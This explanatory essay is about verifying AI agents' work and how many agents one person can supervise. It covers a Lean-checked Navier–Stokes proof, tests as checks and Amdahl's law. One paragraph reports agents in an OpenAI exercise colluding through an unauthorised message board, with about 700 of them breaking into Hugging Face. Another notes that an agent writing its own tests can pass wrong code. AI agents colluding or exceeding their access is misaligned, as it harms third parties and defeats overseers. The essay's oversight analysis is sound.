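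Verification takes a person far less time when a program can do most of it. In September 2026 OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven mathematical problems each with a million-dollar prize. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had wondered for roughly 90 years whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that it can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) calls this breakdown a "blow up".

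TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) gives the number of agents as 10,000. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes a statement by OpenAI that the agents reached the result in about 88 hours. In another 17 hours, GPT-6 Astra put the proof into Lean, a language in which a program can check every step.

Nobody had to read the output of 10,000 agents to know that the proof was correct. People still need to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the Navier–Stokes problem, but the statement is much shorter than the proof, and its length doesn't depend on how many agents worked on it. Repeated attempts are also harmless here because an invalid proof fails the check every time, whereas a useless training method may get a good score if an agent tries it often enough.

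However, Lean checks only whether a proof is correct, so it cannot show where the ideas came from. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had been working on related problems with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster asked OpenAI whether its model had trained on those sessions. According to Davenport (2026), in *It's the Agents, Stupid!*, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its agents had drawn on a researcher's data.

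Checking a result also doesn't reveal what agents did to reach it. Davenport describes another OpenAI exercise, in which 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. A person would need 486 hours to review all the messages and files at 25 seconds each. Stopping such conduct requires limiting what agents can access and using programs to detect breaches, as well as checking results.

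Most software falls between a formal proof and a result that a person has to judge. Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, advises developers to have agents prove the routine 80 per cent of their work with tests or screenshots, and to save human attention for the rest. If tests cut checking from 15 minutes to three, the person who reads summaries could direct ten agents instead of two.

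The saving is real only if the tests cover what matters. If an agent misunderstands a request to refund customers and writes both the code and the test, the code may pass and still refund the wrong people. A person must then check the test against the request, though that may still be quicker than reading all the code. Other fields may have no useful test. Reid and colleagues give the examples of law, where a qualified practitioner has to assess the work, and long-term planning, where nobody can look up the best plan.

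### How many agents people say they can run

Practitioners give very different numbers. In *Your parallel Agent limit*, Osmani (2026) puts his own limit at three or four agents. In his later essay, he expects a "low single digit" for most people. He recommends that people run only as many agents as they can review properly. Two agents working on unfamiliar design problems tire him sooner than four with well-defined tasks, and a clear brief lets him leave an agent alone for longer. So his limit depends on report rate and handling time, as the load formula implies.

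Osmani also compares the user to the part of a computation that cannot run in parallel. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, if a share s of a job has to pass through one person and N agents can divide the rest between them, the job gets faster by a factor of

1/(s + (1 − s)/N).

If a fifth of the job is human judgement, eight agents finish it 3.3 times as fast as one, and 20 agents finish it 4.2 times as fast. No number of agents can finish it more than five times as fast. This assumes that the judgement takes the same time however many agents there are, so it leaves out the time a person loses switching between agents.

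Davenport, who co-wrote a book on agents, thinks a person can stay in control of "perhaps fewer than ten". He argues that nobody could keep track of everything a larger number of agents do, and that large swarms should be illegal. He offers no measurements to support the figure. If keeping track meant reading everything, even ten would be too many, because a single agent working continuously can write faster than a person reads. For someone checking results instead, the limit could be two agents or far more than ten, depending on how long each check takes.

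In March 2026 Duthu limited himself to two agents because each needed constant clarifications and approvals. By June he sometimes ran a dozen and felt less strained than he had with two. The agents could now finish whole tasks by themselves, and a new display showed him which ones were waiting. He concluded that the total number of agents no longer mattered much, and that the limit was how many needed him within the same five minutes, which was almost never more than two.

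A dozen agents can be manageable if each rarely needs him. If each agent independently has a 5 per cent chance of needing him in a given five minutes, or about once every 100 minutes, more than two of the 12 will need him in only 2 per cent of those periods. If each needs him about once every 25 minutes, the share rises to 44 per cent. Fewer interruptions per agent could therefore account for most of the change since March.

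Duthu's dozen also includes sessions that he keeps open in case a reviewer asks for changes, and these need almost no attention while they wait. He used agents to close about 30 small issues in three weeks, or roughly two each working day, though he also had other work. Osmani may well have more output to judge in an hour from his three or four agents than Duthu has from his twelve.

Duthu also writes that his own output takes him less effort partly because his teammates' reviews take more, and that some of the small issues may not have deserved their attention. For simple changes, the team is moving towards reading only the request and the test, confirming that the change does what was requested, and trusting the author for the rest. Duthu doesn't yet know whether this will let faults through.
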